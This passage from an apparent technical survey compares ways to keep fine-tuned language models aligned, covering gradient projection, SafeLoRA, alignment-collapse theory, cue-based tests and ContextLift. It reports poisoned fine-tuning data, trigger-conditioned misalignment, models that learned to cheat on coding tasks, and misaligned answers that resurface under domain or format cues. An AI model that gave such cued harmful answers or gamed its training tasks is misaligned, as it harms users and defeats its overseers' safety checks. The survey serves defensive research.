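Projecting after Adam satisfied the constraint at every step but gave the old answers almost no protection. It is unclear why projecting before Adam worked so much better. Adam's rescaling may have happened to favor the old answers, as it does in the example when it halves the first coordinate. Even with projection before Adam, the model gave only 29.9% of the old answers after 16 of the 128 updates, though it recovered later. A provider can't tell from the rule alone which placement will work, and has to test it with the optimizer it uses.

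### Results on refusals

Alssum and colleagues tested A-GEM on the safety-trained LLaMA2-7B, with stored refusals as preservation data. Each cell shows two attack success rates in percent, the first with clean customer data and the second with 10% harmful examples.

| Method | Math | Movie reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 66.0 / 76.7 | 6.2 / 78.3 | 46.4 / 86.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 16.6 | 1.6 / 15.0 | 0.4 / 6.8 |
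| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5 / 2.3 | 0.7 / 5.9 | 0.5 / 1.7 |
| SafeInstr (rehearsal) | – / 5.8 | – / 6.4 | – / 7.2 |
| SafeLoRA | – / 24.4 | – / 72.4 | – / 35.5 |

On clean data, A-GEM was arguably the best of the continual learning methods compared. It kept the attack success rate at or below 1.6%, and the scores on movie reviews and programming were the same as without protection. Only the math score fell, from 24.8% to 22.6%.

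With A-GEM, poisoned data raised the attack success rate to between 6.8% and 16.6%. This is far below the unprotected rates, but on math and movie reviews it is more than twice the rate with plain rehearsal of safety examples. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of gradient projection when two objectives conflict. Another likely reason is that A-GEM computes a gradient that would strengthen the refusals but uses it only to correct the fine-tuning gradient, so any erosion the projection misses tends to stay. Rehearsal and Dark Experience Replay keep moving the model back toward refusing.

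Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, combine the two ideas. Their method projects the target gradient on conflict, then adds the gradient of a KL penalty on 100 safety examples:

$$g_{final} = g' + \rho\, g_A$$

SafeGrad was tested on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned on 1,000 movie reviews, with some replaced by harmful examples. As the harmful share rose from 5% to 25%, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 34.9% to 53.8% without protection and from 3.1% to 37.5% with rehearsal. With SafeGrad, the rate stayed between 3.3% and 4.4%, and accuracy on the reviews fell by less than a percentage point on average.

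It isn't clear how much of this success comes from the projection. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between the target and safety gradients, which was 0.02 on clean data, −0.05 with 25% harmful data and −0.16 when all the data were harmful. Projection reduces progress on the target by the square of the cosine, which is only about 2.6% at −0.16. Much of the success probably comes from the added KL gradient. SafeGrad also draws a batch of safety examples at every step and gives it full weight, while rehearsal mixed the same 100 examples into a much larger dataset. A fair test would give rehearsal the same weight, or run SafeGrad without the projection.

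The test was also fairly easy, because the safety examples, harmful training examples and test requests all came from versions of one dataset. Alssum and colleagues took these from different sources.

### Results on sycophancy and medical advice

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested seven methods, including gradient projection. They applied the projection at every step, whether or not the gradients conflicted, and before the optimizer used the gradient.

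In the experiment on greatest common divisors, gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical skill and resistance to sycophancy. The preservation data about capital cities apparently gave some protection on other subjects too. But the error bars were wide even with six seeds. The method also had no strength setting to vary, so it produced a single point rather than a curve, as other methods did.

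The experiment on bad medical advice comes closest to testing projection on emergent misalignment. Azarbal and colleagues don't single out gradient projection there. They rank only direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, alongside the KL penalty. Kaczér and colleagues didn't test gradient projection.

### Restricting the adapter with O-LoRA and SafeLoRA

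O-LoRA applies the idea of orthogonality to adapters instead of gradients. It trains one adapter per task and penalizes overlap between the directions they use. Azarbal and colleagues gave it one adapter for the preservation data and another for the target data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(T) + \lambda\, \lVert A_{pres}\, A_{task}^\top \rVert^2$$

Here $A_{pres}$ and $A_{task}$ are the adapters' matrices. The method performed so poorly that the paper's plots omit it. One probable reason is that the model was already aligned before either adapter was trained. An adapter trained on 300 examples of good behavior then has little to learn, and its directions provide little information about where the original weights store that behavior.

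SafeLoRA modifies the adapter after fine-tuning. For each layer, it subtracts the base model's weights from the safety-trained model's weights to find the directions in which post-training moved the layer, then projects the adapter *onto* those directions. It requires no preservation data or further training, but like MagMax it requires the base model.

SafeLoRA's results were weak. In tests by Alssum and colleagues on poisoned data, it kept task scores close to normal, but attacks still succeeded 72.4% of the time after training on movie reviews, hardly better than with no protection. It also did worse than other methods on bad medical advice, and Azarbal and colleagues omitted it from the sycophancy plot because it performed poorly. They suggest that the difference between the base and post-trained weights captures properties such as refusal, but not resistance to sycophancy, since post-training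 presumably makes sycophancy worse.

That explanation doesn't cover the failure on refusals, where the direction should have been right. But projecting an update onto a direction keeps movement both ways along it, so an update that reversed the safety training could pass through. Whether this happened in the experiment is unknown.

### Safety training as the new task

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses projection for the opposite purpose. It treats safety training as the new task and general ability as the behavior to preserve, because safety training often makes a model slightly worse at other things, such as recalling facts or following detailed instructions.

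Their method, OGPSA, computes one gradient on examples of helpfulness and another on examples of truthfulness. It builds a matrix $U$ whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning both gradients, and projects every safety gradient $g$:

$$\tilde{g} = g - U U^\top g$$

It always projects, and it recomputes $U$ every 5 steps in DPO or every 30 in supervised fine-tuning.

On Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary supervised safety training raised the StrongREJECT score, where higher is safer, from 44.8 to 90.5, but lowered instruction-following from 64.3% to 57.3%. With OGPSA, the scores were 87.4 and 63.0%, so the projection recovered most of the lost instruction-following but scored about three points lower on safety than ordinary training. OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes to train, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary training and 4 hours 5 minutes for mixing in 10,000 general examples.

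These results are encouraging for projection, but the problem is easier than the one a provider faces. The developer writes the safety data, so nobody has poisoned them. Learning to refuse also doesn't require a model to forget facts, so most of the interference should be accidental, and projection can remove it without opposing the new task. Training on bad medical advice, by contrast, rewards broad harmfulness, so removing the interference could oppose the task.

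### The theory of alignment collapse

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Max Springer and colleagues at Princeton argue that even with projection methods, the curvature of the loss can still pull training toward safety-relevant weights.

The theory concerns gradient descent with infinitely small steps from aligned weights $\theta^*$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at $\theta^*$ and $H$ its matrix of second derivatives. Let $F$ be the Fisher information for a safety skill, and $P$ the projection onto the few directions in which $F$ is largest, called the sensitive subspace. There are three conditions:

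- *Low-rank sensitivity.* Nearly all the curvature of the safety skill lies in the sensitive subspace, so movement elsewhere does almost no harm.
- *Initial orthogonality.* The fine-tuning gradient starts out almost perpendicular to that subspace: $\lVert P g \rVert \le \varepsilon$.
- *Curvature coupling.* The gradient turns toward the subspace as training proceeds: $\lVert F^{1/2} P H g \rVert \ge \gamma$.

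The proof begins by expanding the path of the weights over a short training time $t$:

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2} H g + O(t^3)$$

Within the sensitive subspace, the first term nearly vanishes because of initial orthogonality. The second contributes at least $\gamma t^2/2$ after weighting by $F^{1/2}$. The safety loss is roughly half the square of that weighted movement, so it grows at least as fast as

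$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \tfrac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}$$

A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, is enough to show the mechanism. Both weights start at zero, the fine-tuning loss is $-a - ab$, and the safety loss is $50b^2$. At first only $a$ moves, because the slope of the fine-tuning loss in $b$ is $-a$, which is zero. Once $a$ has grown, raising $b$ also lowers the fine-tuning loss, so $b$ starts to grow. Early in training, at time $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $b$ is about $t^2/2$, so the safety loss is about $12.5t^4$.

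The theory assumes that the aligned model is already optimal for the skill, with exactly the ideal probability for every answer. An appendix replaces this with a weaker condition on the safety loss near $\theta^*$. The general proof also doesn't establish the fourth-power law as stated. Its quadratic estimate of the safety loss has an error of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ for small $t$, so subtracting the error can make the lower bound negative. The example with two weights avoids this problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic.

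The experiments test only parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe replies and found that a few directions dominated it. A matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so the evidence is the steep drop among those. They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and computed how much the total weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the overlap mostly separated harmful datasets from benign ones. With LoRA, it showed no such clear relation to harm. They didn't check the fourth-power law or test any projection method, and they didn't measure the curvature coupling because it takes too much computation.

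### Whether recomputing the gradient avoids the problem

Springer and colleagues conclude that projection gives only temporary protection "unless projections are continuously updated". Their theorem doesn't show this, because it describes training without projection. In plain gradient descent, removing the gradient's component in the sensitive subspace at every step keeps the weights from moving in that subspace, however curved the loss is. A fixed projection could still fail if the sensitive subspace rotated during training, but that needs a separate proof.

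A-GEM recomputes its reference gradient at every step. In the two-weight example, ten plain steps with a learning rate of 0.1 bring $b$ to 0.47 and the safety loss to 11.1. With A-GEM, $b$ rises to 0.01 on the second step, which makes the safety gradient nonzero. The rule then blocks all further movement, so the safety loss stays at 0.005.

The example also shows that A-GEM couldn't act until some harm had occurred. If a model is already optimal on the preservation data, the average gradient on that data is zero, and the gradient from a small batch is mostly noise. Real models aren't optimal, but they may come close on prompts they firmly refuse.

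Ma and colleagues give a more complete account of what a fresh gradient can fix. They write the total rise in the old loss exactly as a sum over steps:

$$L(\theta_T) - L(\theta_0) = \sum_t \left( h_t^\top u_t + a_t^\top u_t + s_t^\top u_t + r_t \right)$$

$u_t$ is the actual weight change and $h_t$ is the gradient used for the projection. The projection controls only the first term. The second term comes from the mismatch $a_t$ between the preservation sample and the behavior it is meant to represent, the third from the staleness $s_t$ of the stored gradient, and the fourth from curvature within a single step. Recomputing the gradient every step removes the third term but leaves the second and fourth.

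In their first experiments, recomputing the gradient wasn't enough to preserve Mistral's behavior. They projected Adam's output using a gradient that was either fresh or up to eight steps old, computed on 12 or 48 examples. Mistral kept only about 4% of its old answers under every setting, even though all 8,192 updates met the constraint. The ablation by Sun and colleagues favors fresh gradients more, but its results are mixed. After DPO, accuracy on short factual questions was 3.35% when they recomputed the subspace every five steps. When they never recomputed it, accuracy was 1.50%, about the same as without projection. On a broader knowledge test, the version that never recomputed the subspace scored highest.

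So the collapse theory is a good reason not to compute a projection once and use it for a whole fine-tune. It is a much weaker argument against A-GEM, whose results on clean data also show that refusals can persist after three passes over thousands of examples.

### Why behavior can still change on other prompts

A-GEM protects the average loss over a batch, so the loss on individual prompts can still change a lot. For example, the preservation gradient (−1, 2) could be the mean of two prompts' gradients, (−3, 2) and (1, 2). An update with the projected gradient (2, 1) would then raise the loss on the first prompt by $4\eta$ and lower it on the second by the same amount.

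Separate constraints for different kinds of prompts reduce this problem. Ma and colleagues compared them with a single average, applying the projection before Adam in both cases. The separate constraints raised the share of old answers kept on the stricter sets from 54.6% to 77.4%, but lowered accuracy on the new task from 92.0% to 89.0%.

Projection doesn't constrain the loss on prompts outside the preservation data, and it can raise that loss more than the plain step would. Suppose an unsampled prompt has the gradient (−1, −1). The plain step raises its loss by $2\eta$ and the projected step by $3\eta$, because the projection redirected the update. EWC had the same effect in the earlier example, when it moved the change into weights that looked unimportant.

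The choice of reference data mattered in Sun and colleagues' experiments. DPO reduced accuracy on short factual questions from 3.33% to 1.57%. Accuracy was 1.94% when they projected against only a helpfulness gradient, and 3.17% when they projected against only a truthfulness gradient.

Using ordinary chat as preservation data does not prevent emergent misalignment on other prompts, and Li and colleagues found the most harmful answers on prompts close to the target data. They measured closeness by activations and left gradient matching to future work. Gradients would be a more useful measure for projection, because a preservation example protects another prompt only to the extent that their gradients align.

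Preservation examples close to the target would cover more of the risk, but as with rehearsal, they may contradict the target. Projection then slows learning, and when the target and preservation gradients have a cosine of −0.95, each step makes 90% less progress on the target.

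## Testing with prompts that resemble the training data

Nearly all the low misalignment rates reported so far come from short questions unrelated to the fine-tuning data. But a customer who fine-tunes a model on medical questions will mostly use it for medicine, so its real prompts will often resemble the training data. Rehearsal protects much less well on such prompts.

A *cue* is a feature of the training data that appears in a test prompt, such as its subject, its format or the situation the user describes. The *cued rate* is the general misalignment rate on prompts with a cue.

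### Poisonous fish and Python strings

Dubiński and colleagues built a set of recipes in which every fish or seafood recipe includes something poisonous, such as oleander leaves on baked cod, and all the others are safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixes with 10%, 20% or 30% poisonous recipes, then asked the models each of Betley's eight questions in its ordinary form and in a version that mentions fish or the sea.

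With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, was no worse than before fine-tuning. GPT-4.1, by contrast, gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with only 10% poisonous recipes.

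Insecure code had a larger effect. The researchers mixed Betley's insecure-code examples with helpful chat data in various proportions and trained three models per mix. As a cue, they used a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that asked for every answer as a Python string inside a template. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was below 0.4% on the standard questions and 22.3% with the coding format. GPT-4.1's rate was below 2.1% on the standard questions and 31.2% with the coding format. Even with 5% insecure code, the models showed some misalignment when cued.

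A mix with 20% insecure code has four helpful examples for every insecure one, which is a rehearsal ratio of 400%. The highest ratio that Kaczér and colleagues tried was 50%. With 90% insecure code, a ratio of 11%, GPT-4o's cued rate was 25.0%. Raising the ratio from 11% to 400% therefore barely changed GPT-4o's behavior under the cue, although either ratio was enough to make it look safe on the standard questions.

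Several cues produce the effect. Misalignment also rose when the researchers put the questions into a web-application template or a fill-in-the-blank code template, and rose somewhat less when they added a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, showed the same pattern with insecure code and bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was just a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

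This sensitivity to cues also appears without rehearsal. In the original experiments, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 20% of the standard questions and to 65% when the prompt suggested coding. Adding chat data mostly removed the misbehavior that appeared without a cue.

### Training on good examples afterward

Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then tried to repair it with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful chat. After 10,000 examples, its rate on cued prompts was 0.41%, about ten times its rate on the standard questions.

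That ratio sounds worse than it is because the counts are small. With eight questions and 100 answers per question from each of three models, 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400, compared with about one without the cue. The cued misalignment was concentrated in two of the eight questions. For GPT-4o, a long repair removed almost all of the misalignment that this cue could reveal, but mixing did not. The pattern was similar in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, where some cued misalignment remained even after about 43,000 examples.

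A whole type of task can also act as a cue. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the models' misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents.

### A correlation between context and bad answers

Mai and Kaczér tested cues on the bad-advice datasets, using the 7-billion-parameter model and 20% rehearsal data described earlier. Each cue is one sentence about the user's situation, with no request. For example, a user mentions changing all the administrator passwords at work, then asks how to make a quick buck. Rehearsal had kept the rate on the standard questions below 6%, but a domain cue raised it to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for legal and 58.2% for medical advice.

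They attribute this to a spurious correlation, in which a feature predicts the right output in the training data without being the reason for it. A prompt has two parts, the user's situation and the request. Both parts concern security in the target data, where the answers are bad, and neither does in the rehearsal data, where the answers are good. A model can therefore fit all the training data by giving bad answers only to security requests or by giving them to any prompt that mentions security. More rehearsal data of the same kind fits both rules equally well, so adding it doesn't favor the narrower one.

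This would also explain why varying the rehearsal ratio so widely made so little difference to GPT-4o. But a model can tie its misbehavior to a context even without good examples in its fine-tuning data. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on harmful examples only, each of which included a trigger. When test prompts included the trigger, 12.2% to 22.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with at most 1.0% when they didn't. Rephrased triggers also produced misaligned answers, so the models were responding to the trigger's meaning rather than its exact words.

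In that experiment, the contrast may have come from the models' earlier training, in which prompts without the trigger had good answers. If so, a provider can't avoid the problem by leaving out rehearsal, and needs examples of good behavior in the context of the target data.

### Attaching the context to harmless requests

Examples close to the target risk contradicting it. Mai and Kaczér avoid this by borrowing only the situation from the target data and pairing it with an unrelated request. Their method, ContextLift, has four steps:

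1. Take the opening sentences of each target prompt, up to the first one that contains a question mark or a phrase such as "can you". Keep the result if it has between 6 and 60 words.
2. Set the amount of preservation data as usual. For 5,400 target examples and a ratio of 20%, this is 1,080 examples.
3. Fill half of that number with ordinary chat examples. Fill the other half with copies of the same examples, each with one of the borrowed contexts attached and its good answer unchanged. The context goes before the request in 70% of the copies and after it in the rest.
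4. Interleave all of this with the target data and train.

One ordinary example asks for the Instagram account of Elsa from *Frozen*. In its copy, the user first describes feeling overwhelmed by security alerts on a laptop. The answer is still about Elsa, so the copy conflicts with the rule "give bad answers whenever security comes up" but not with the rule about security requests.

The provider doesn't need to know whether the target data are harmful, or even what they are about. A simple text rule extracts the contexts, and the amount of training is the same as with ordinary rehearsal.

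The table shows the percentage of coherent answers that were misaligned under a domain cue, over three seeds. All the protected models had the same 20% of added data.

| Training | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 63.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Ordinary rehearsal | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| Copies without a context | 22.1 | 39.8 | 59.1 |
| Copies with everyday contexts | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
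| ContextLift | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

On every dataset, the worst run with ContextLift was better than the best run with ordinary rehearsal. The models kept the target behavior, giving bad advice on 93% to 99% of held-out requests from the target domain. The two methods had about the same rates on the standard questions, so those questions alone would not have shown ContextLift's advantage.

ContextLift also worked when harmful examples were a minority. When 600 bad-advice examples were mixed with 5,400 helpful conversations, cued rates were 7.5% to 18.3% with ordinary rehearsal and 2.0% to 4.1% with ContextLift. The largest drop in accuracy on harmless tasks was 1.3 points, which was within the noise.

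Everyday contexts achieved about three quarters of ContextLift's improvement over copies without a context, even though they came from ordinary chat conversations. This is more than one would expect from the correlation account, because copies with everyday contexts never pair a legal or medical situation with a good answer. The model also hadn't learned to misbehave whenever a user describes a situation. After ordinary rehearsal, everyday cues led to misaligned answers only 1.1% of the time for security and 1.7% for legal advice, though the rate was 11.7% for medical advice.

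The copies may also help in a simpler way, by teaching the model to answer the question. Many of the unprotected model's cued answers responded to the cue and ignored the question, whereas the right answer in the copies always addresses the request, whatever else the user mentions. Copies with any context would teach this, and a model that answers the question has less opportunity to give bad advice about the cue. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation separately.

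Mai and Kaczér tested ContextLift on only one 7-billion-parameter model, with LoRA and a single rehearsal ratio. Only 7% to 15% of the prompts in their three main datasets had a usable context, and none of the prompts in a dataset of contract clauses did. ContextLift can't cover cues missing from the customer's prompts, so it would protect against a Python format only if the prompts contained one. It also repeats sentences from the customer's data, often ones with personal details, so the copies need the same privacy protection as the originals.

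### Whether a cued answer is a side effect

If the target is bad medical advice, a bad answer to a medical question is intended. A cue can turn a general prompt into a question within the fine-tune's target. "I've had enough of my husband" is a general complaint, but after a sentence about a divorce it sounds like a request for legal advice. One of the remaining bad answers to this prompt was about hidden assets.

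Mai and Kaczér had their judge model separate cued prompts that are clearly general from those that could be requests for domain advice. On the clearly general prompts, misalignment rates after ordinary rehearsal were 17.0%, 35.9% and 52.4% for security, legal and medical advice, only a little lower than on all cued prompts. With ContextLift, the rates were 2.5%, 3.3% and 10.6%. Ambiguous prompts therefore explain little of the misalignment that remained after ordinary rehearsal, but much of what remained after ContextLift on legal advice.

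They also read all 471 misaligned cued answers from the ContextLift models. In 74% to 90% of them, depending on the dataset, the model answered the cue instead of the question. On medical advice, three cues about a health problem the user was trying to treat accounted for two thirds of the misaligned answers.

These answers are harder to classify. A user who mentions a burn but asks about something else hasn't requested medical advice, so harmful advice about the burn is a side effect by the strict definition. But that advice is much closer to the trained behavior than a wish to enslave humanity. Mai and Kaczér don't give the same breakdown for ordinary rehearsal. If its bad answers were also mostly about the cue, the 58.2% would overstate how much *broad* misalignment had returned.

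The coding format is cleaner evidence on this point because it doesn't introduce a topic on which the model could give bad advice. A harmful answer about gender roles has little to do with insecure code, even when it is written inside a Python string.

An ordinary customer, such as a company that fine-tunes on medical questions, doesn't want any bad medical advice, so the provider can count every harmful answer as a failure, with or without a cue. Distinguishing harmful answers given with a cue from those given without one matters mainly in experiments where harm is the target. Otherwise, a protection could look worse simply because it preserved the target well.

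### Correcting or adding examples

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) also finds that data close to the problem work better than general chat. Epifano fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, after which 28.5% of the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. Deleting a quarter of the bad-advice examples lowered the rate to 26.8%, while replacing the same examples with correct answers lowered it to 19.5%. Deleting half the bad-advice examples gave a rate of 26.3%, and correcting half gave 14.1%.

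Corrections also worked well as a repair. Epifano trained the misaligned model for 107 more steps on one of three datasets. The misalignment rate fell to 2.4% with corrected answers to the original prompts, 2.5% with correct answers to other medical questions, and 14.9% with general chat. A provider that discovers bad examples after training can therefore repair the model with correct answers from the same field, without correcting the original examples.

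Both approaches remove the target behavior along with its side effects. They suit a customer whose data contain mistakes, but not one who needs the flawed examples, such as a teacher of secure programming. Epifano didn't test with cues, so we don't know how much misalignment the repaired models still had in medical contexts.

Harmless data can cause a similar problem. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small open models on 1,000 examples in which keeping or sharing data is good advice, such as preserving research data so that others can repeat a study. The models then gave similar advice about app users' private data. Their misalignment rates on privacy questions rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%. The rates were below 1% on Betley's eight questions, which are the standard test, so that test would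 not have detected the problem.

Bakman and colleagues added up to 4,000 general safety examples, four times the amount of target data, but the privacy problem remained. Adding about 50 good answers to privacy questions returned its rate to the level before fine-tuning. These examples don't conflict with the target, because advice to preserve research data can stay the same. However, it is hard to know in advance that privacy is the area at risk.

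*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) studies a related setting, inoculation prompting, in which training prompts explicitly ask for the bad behavior. It reduces leakage by repeating a few clean examples under varied prompts.

### Missing tests of penalties and projection

No published study appears to have used cued prompts to test whether a KL penalty, a weight penalty or gradient projection prevents emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues exclude KL penalties because these are uncommon in commercial post-training. Mai and Kaczér compare only methods that change the data. The results in earlier sections for the two penalties and gradient projection therefore all come from prompts without deliberate cues.

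The closest test uses a method that matches outputs across prompts. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) started with three models that misbehaved when a particular system prompt was present. They trained each model to answer as it would without that prompt. Misalignment under the prompt fell to nearly zero, and it also fell under paraphrases and indirect versions. This is encouraging for output penalties, but all the models had gone through inoculation prompting, and the researchers knew which prompt triggered the misbehavior and trained on it.

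One result for projection is discouraging, though the test did not use cues. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a run that removed directions associated with a harmful persona from the weight gradients. The broad misalignment rate was 26.6% with this projection and 26.7% without it. A-GEM instead projects against the gradient on preservation data, so it could behave differently.

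In theory, cued tests should show that a KL penalty, weight importances and reference gradients computed on everyday chat have the same gap in coverage as rehearsal, because none of them measures how the model behaves when a user mentions a lawsuit.

A KL penalty on the *target* data restrains the model on the prompts that carry the cues, so it might lower the cued rate more than rehearsal does. It also suppresses the target behavior, so a fair comparison would need models with the same in-domain rate. ContextLift's copies would also be easy to try as preservation data for a KL penalty or for projection, since neither method depends on how the examples were chosen.

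### How to build a cued test

A provider can build a cued test from the customer's data before training starts.

1. **List what the target prompts have in common.** This includes the subject, the user's situation, the kind of task, the format and any standing instructions, even a default system prompt that the software inserts. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) finds that misalignment spreads more readily between prompts with the same type of task than between prompts from the same domain, so the test should vary both.

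2. **Write cues that contain no request.** Mai and Kaczér used ten one-sentence cues per dataset and attached each to the same eight questions. Format cues need a separate set of prompts. None of the test cues should appear in the preservation data.

3. **Write a matching everyday cue for each domain cue.** For the sentence about changing passwords, Mai and Kaczér's match is about reorganizing recipe cards and labeling spice jars. This measures what any extra sentence does. After ordinary rehearsal on medical advice, the misalignment rate was 5.6% with no cue, 11.7% with an everyday cue and 58.2% with a domain cue. Of the 52.6-point increase, about 6 points came from adding any situation at all, and the rest from the medical content.

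4. **Check which cues are close to the training data inside the model.** The distance measure that Li and colleagues used needs only the reference model's activations, so a provider can rank cues with it before fine-tuning. In their advice datasets, closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, so it's better to compare different cues on the same question than to compare different questions.

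Similar wording predicts the return of misalignment less reliably than similar activations do. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tested which system prompts brought back misalignment in two Qwen models. Activation similarity had rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.77 with the misalignment rate, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for text similarity. They chose the layer that gave the best correlation, so the advantage may be smaller in practice, and all their fine-tuned models were trained with inoculation prompting.

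5. **Test several models.** The reference model shows whether a cue causes bad answers by itself. An unprotected fine-tune shows whether there was anything to prevent. If the target data are harmful, a model trained on good answers from the same domain shows how much of the effect comes from the harm. For example, GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code that users had openly requested for teaching gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test prompt had a similar classroom framing. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same framing, so it wasn't the framing alone that caused the misalignment.

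6. **Separate general prompts from possible domain requests, and read the bad answers.** The provider should report both groups, along with the share of incoherent answers. In Mai and Kaczér's unprotected models, about 40% of cued answers were incoherent, which inflated the misalignment rate among the rest.

7. **Collect enough answers, from more than one training run.** If none of 800 answers is misaligned, the true rate on those prompts could still be nearly 0.4%, by the usual 95% standard. Even this assumes that the answers are independent, and a hundred answers to one question are not.

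A clean result applies only to the cues tested. Dubiński and colleagues found that some inoculated models misbehaved under prompts that shared only a few words with the training instruction, or even said the opposite, and few testers would think to try such prompts. If the test does find a problem, the provider can add preservation examples with the missing context and train again. It should then write new cues for the next test, because the old ones influenced the choice of data.

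## Comparison with training less and with methods aimed at the unwanted trait

Fine-tuning that teaches a model less of a harmful target usually causes less general misalignment, so a method that only slows learning can appear to protect the model. To be worth using, a protective method should leave the model better behaved than ordinary fine-tuning stopped early, when the model has learned the target equally well.

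In some tests, methods that act directly on the unwanted trait prevented more misalignment than continual learning methods did, but the user has to know what to prevent.

### Stopping early and learning more slowly

Zhang and colleagues compared training loss with alignment on broad questions for several models and datasets. In most cases, misalignment rose as the loss fell, roughly in line with the logarithm of the loss. In the learning-rate experiment on risky financial advice, the correlation between loss and alignment score was 0.84 on 320 questions from a harmfulness benchmark and 0.51 on 200 ordinary user questions.

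The schedules' apparent effect depended on the size of the test. On the 320 questions, a run with a lower loss than another never scored more than 1.5 points out of 100 higher on alignment. On Betley's questions in their 24 versions, such a gap reached 16 points. On the other two question sets, these gaps shrank steadily as the researchers added questions, so a small test could easily make an ordinary change of schedule look protective.

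Stopping early does help when fine-tuning on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during each fine-tune and looked for the latest one whose alignment did not differ significantly from that of the same model trained on secure code. Seven runs, each a different combination of model and random seed, ended up misaligned. At the chosen checkpoints, these runs had reached an average of 93% of their final target skill, and five had reached at least 90%. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, had reached at least 93% of its final skill by step 8 of 40.

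Misalignment was much harder to avoid when models were trained on bad medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after only 39% of the training progress, and stopping early never prevented this while keeping 90% of the target skill. The right stopping point for Qwen3-235B also varied, from step 24 with one seed to step 12 with the other, when the model had learned only 75% of the task. A provider would therefore have to test several checkpoints for every job. Schreiber and Goldstein also had a harmless version of the data for comparison, which a provider would lack. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, but the early-stopped DeepSeek model resisted them about as well as its secure-code control.

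OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not provide intermediate checkpoints, so the GPT-4o experiment lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the gap in alignment between the insecure-code and secure-code models shrank by 76.5%. A weak KL penalty did about as well on code with a 7-billion-parameter model. The models and measures differ, but lowering the learning rate is a serious alternative to the penalty on this dataset.

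### Adapter rank and the choice of optimizer

A lower LoRA rank also limits what a model can learn, but the evidence is mixed on whether this reduces misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. The general misalignment rate was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32, 1.3% at rank 64 and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. Higher-rank models answered more questions in code, which the judge can't easily score, but the rate also fell among prose answers, from 15.8% at rank 1 to 3.1% at rank 64.

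They suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity for a separate insecure-coding skill, so training strengthens a harmful persona that the model already has. Here the most restricted fine-tune was the worst. But the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions showed no such pattern, and full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice still led to a misalignment rate of 22%. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval found the opposite in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, where misalignment rose steadily with rank. So neither a high nor a low rank reliably protects against misalignment.

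Drake and Eberstadt also tried a uniform penalty on weight changes, which could in theory favor broad misalignment, during full fine-tuning on insecure code. General misalignment was 0.12% without the penalty and 1.12% at the highest strength, while the share of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero. They interpreted the misalignment result as no effect. The rise is in the direction the theory predicts, but it amounts to about eight answers out of 800 in a single run. Because there was hardly any misalignment without the penalty, the experiment also couldn't show whether such a penalty prevents it.

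The optimizer affects forgetting. Most open models were pretrained with Adam, and Muon is a newer alternative. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) found evidence that switching to Muon for fine-tuning disrupts pretrained knowledge, and that stronger updates disrupt it more. LoRA narrowed the gap between the two optimizers. They studied lost knowledge and task performance, so their results don't show whether Muon makes emergent misalignment more or less likely.

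### Comparing methods at equal target learning

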